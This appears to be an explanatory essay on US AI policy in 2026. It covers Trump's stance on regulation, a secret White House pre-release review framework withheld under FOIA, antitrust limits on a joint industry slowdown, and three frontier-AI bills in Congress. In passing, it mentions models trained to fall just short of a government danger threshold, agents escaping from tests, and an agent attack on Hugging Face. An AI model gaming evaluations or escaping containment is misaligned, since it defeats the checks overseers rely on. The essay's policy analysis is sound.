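According to ABC News, Trump asked in one of the posts when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but the question weakens his claim of a hoax. If the executives expect regulation to ruin them, they are not asking for it to make money, and are most likely asking because they are worried.

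Trump could answer that the AI companies expect to profit from regulation, as companies sometimes do. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. Burry suspected the same of the AI companies. But if they would profit from regulation, it would not bankrupt them, so Trump cannot consistently make both accusations.

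His language about guardrails had softened by November, when he said after meeting President Xi that the two countries needed some "joint" ones.

### The secret framework

By the beginning of August, the White House had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over government power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group sued on 1 September and also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

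A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The day after Trump's call, the AI critic Gary Marcus said the president loudly opposed regulation while quietly practising it. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly".

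The government and Protect Democracy agreed in September on what to produce, but the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, gives details from the office's letter of 30 October in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.

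The office relied on exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws keep secret, and for privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice. Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact score at which the NSA labels a model dangerous could train a model to fall just short of it. But that doesn't justify hiding which law the government is using. A final policy is usually harder to withhold as internal discussion than a draft is, so the claim that the framework is classified may matter most in court.

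The White House also tightened its control over the staff who assess AI. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be independent, but in November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits Trump's idea that the president is the guardrail, though it could also be an attempt to coordinate the many agencies involved.

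### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei's plan also needed the government because of antitrust law. Competitors normally have to decide separately what to sell, what to charge and how fast to improve their products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between them that unreasonably restrain trade, because customers would lose the benefits of competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can each decide independently to train their models more slowly without breaking antitrust law, but if they agree to do so, a subscriber can complain of paying the same monthly fee for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

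A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not opt out because it thought competition unsafe.

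Agreements between competitors can also make the public less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. If AI companies agreed among themselves how fast to improve, a judge would have reason to ask whether safety was their real purpose.

Some kinds of cooperation between AI companies carry more antitrust risk than others. If engineers from two companies compare notes on how agents escape from tests, this does customers very little harm. An agreement to limit how capable next year's models may be is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one.

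On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The suit concerns the executives' statements, not the president's call.

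The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Executives can want the same thing, and say so publicly on the same day, without having promised each other anything. Altman's statement that no company should make its safety depend on its rivals helps the defence. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately for weeks, which may be more useful to the subscribers, although those talks could have been about safety methods rather than speed.

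A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would not have prevented this suit, because customers can bring antitrust cases themselves and claim three times their losses. Protecting the companies from such suits would take an act of Congress. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations are safe, but they would not have permission to limit competition.

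If a law set the pace, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, since companies that obey a legal limit are not colluding. Huang and Sacks did not want such a law and said that worried labs should slow down on their own. Antitrust law pushes labs in the same direction, because each can legally slow down alone but coordinating a slowdown is legally risky. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a company can slow down only if its rivals do too.

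### The proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

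| Proposal | Main backer or status | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

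The MONITOR Act would openly create the approval system that Conner says the administration already runs in secret. Companies might even prefer it, because they would know what to expect from a written law.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's idea of pacing, because only it would let the government limit the growth of capabilities. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is too late if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could threaten the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

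Supporters of these proposals can point to public unease about AI, though people can distrust AI without wanting to slow it down. CSIS judged in June that Trump's hands-off approach put him "at odds with most of the country". The Gallup and Annenberg polls were about local data centres, not the pace of training. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down might also change their mind if told that Chinese companies would carry on.

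The proposals had little time left in early December, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. A later bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Nothing he told Huang commits him to a veto, and the day before the call he had accepted that some regulation was needed. But he showed in June that he could hold back a model without a new law, so he has less reason than most presidents to want a law that would bind him to published rules.
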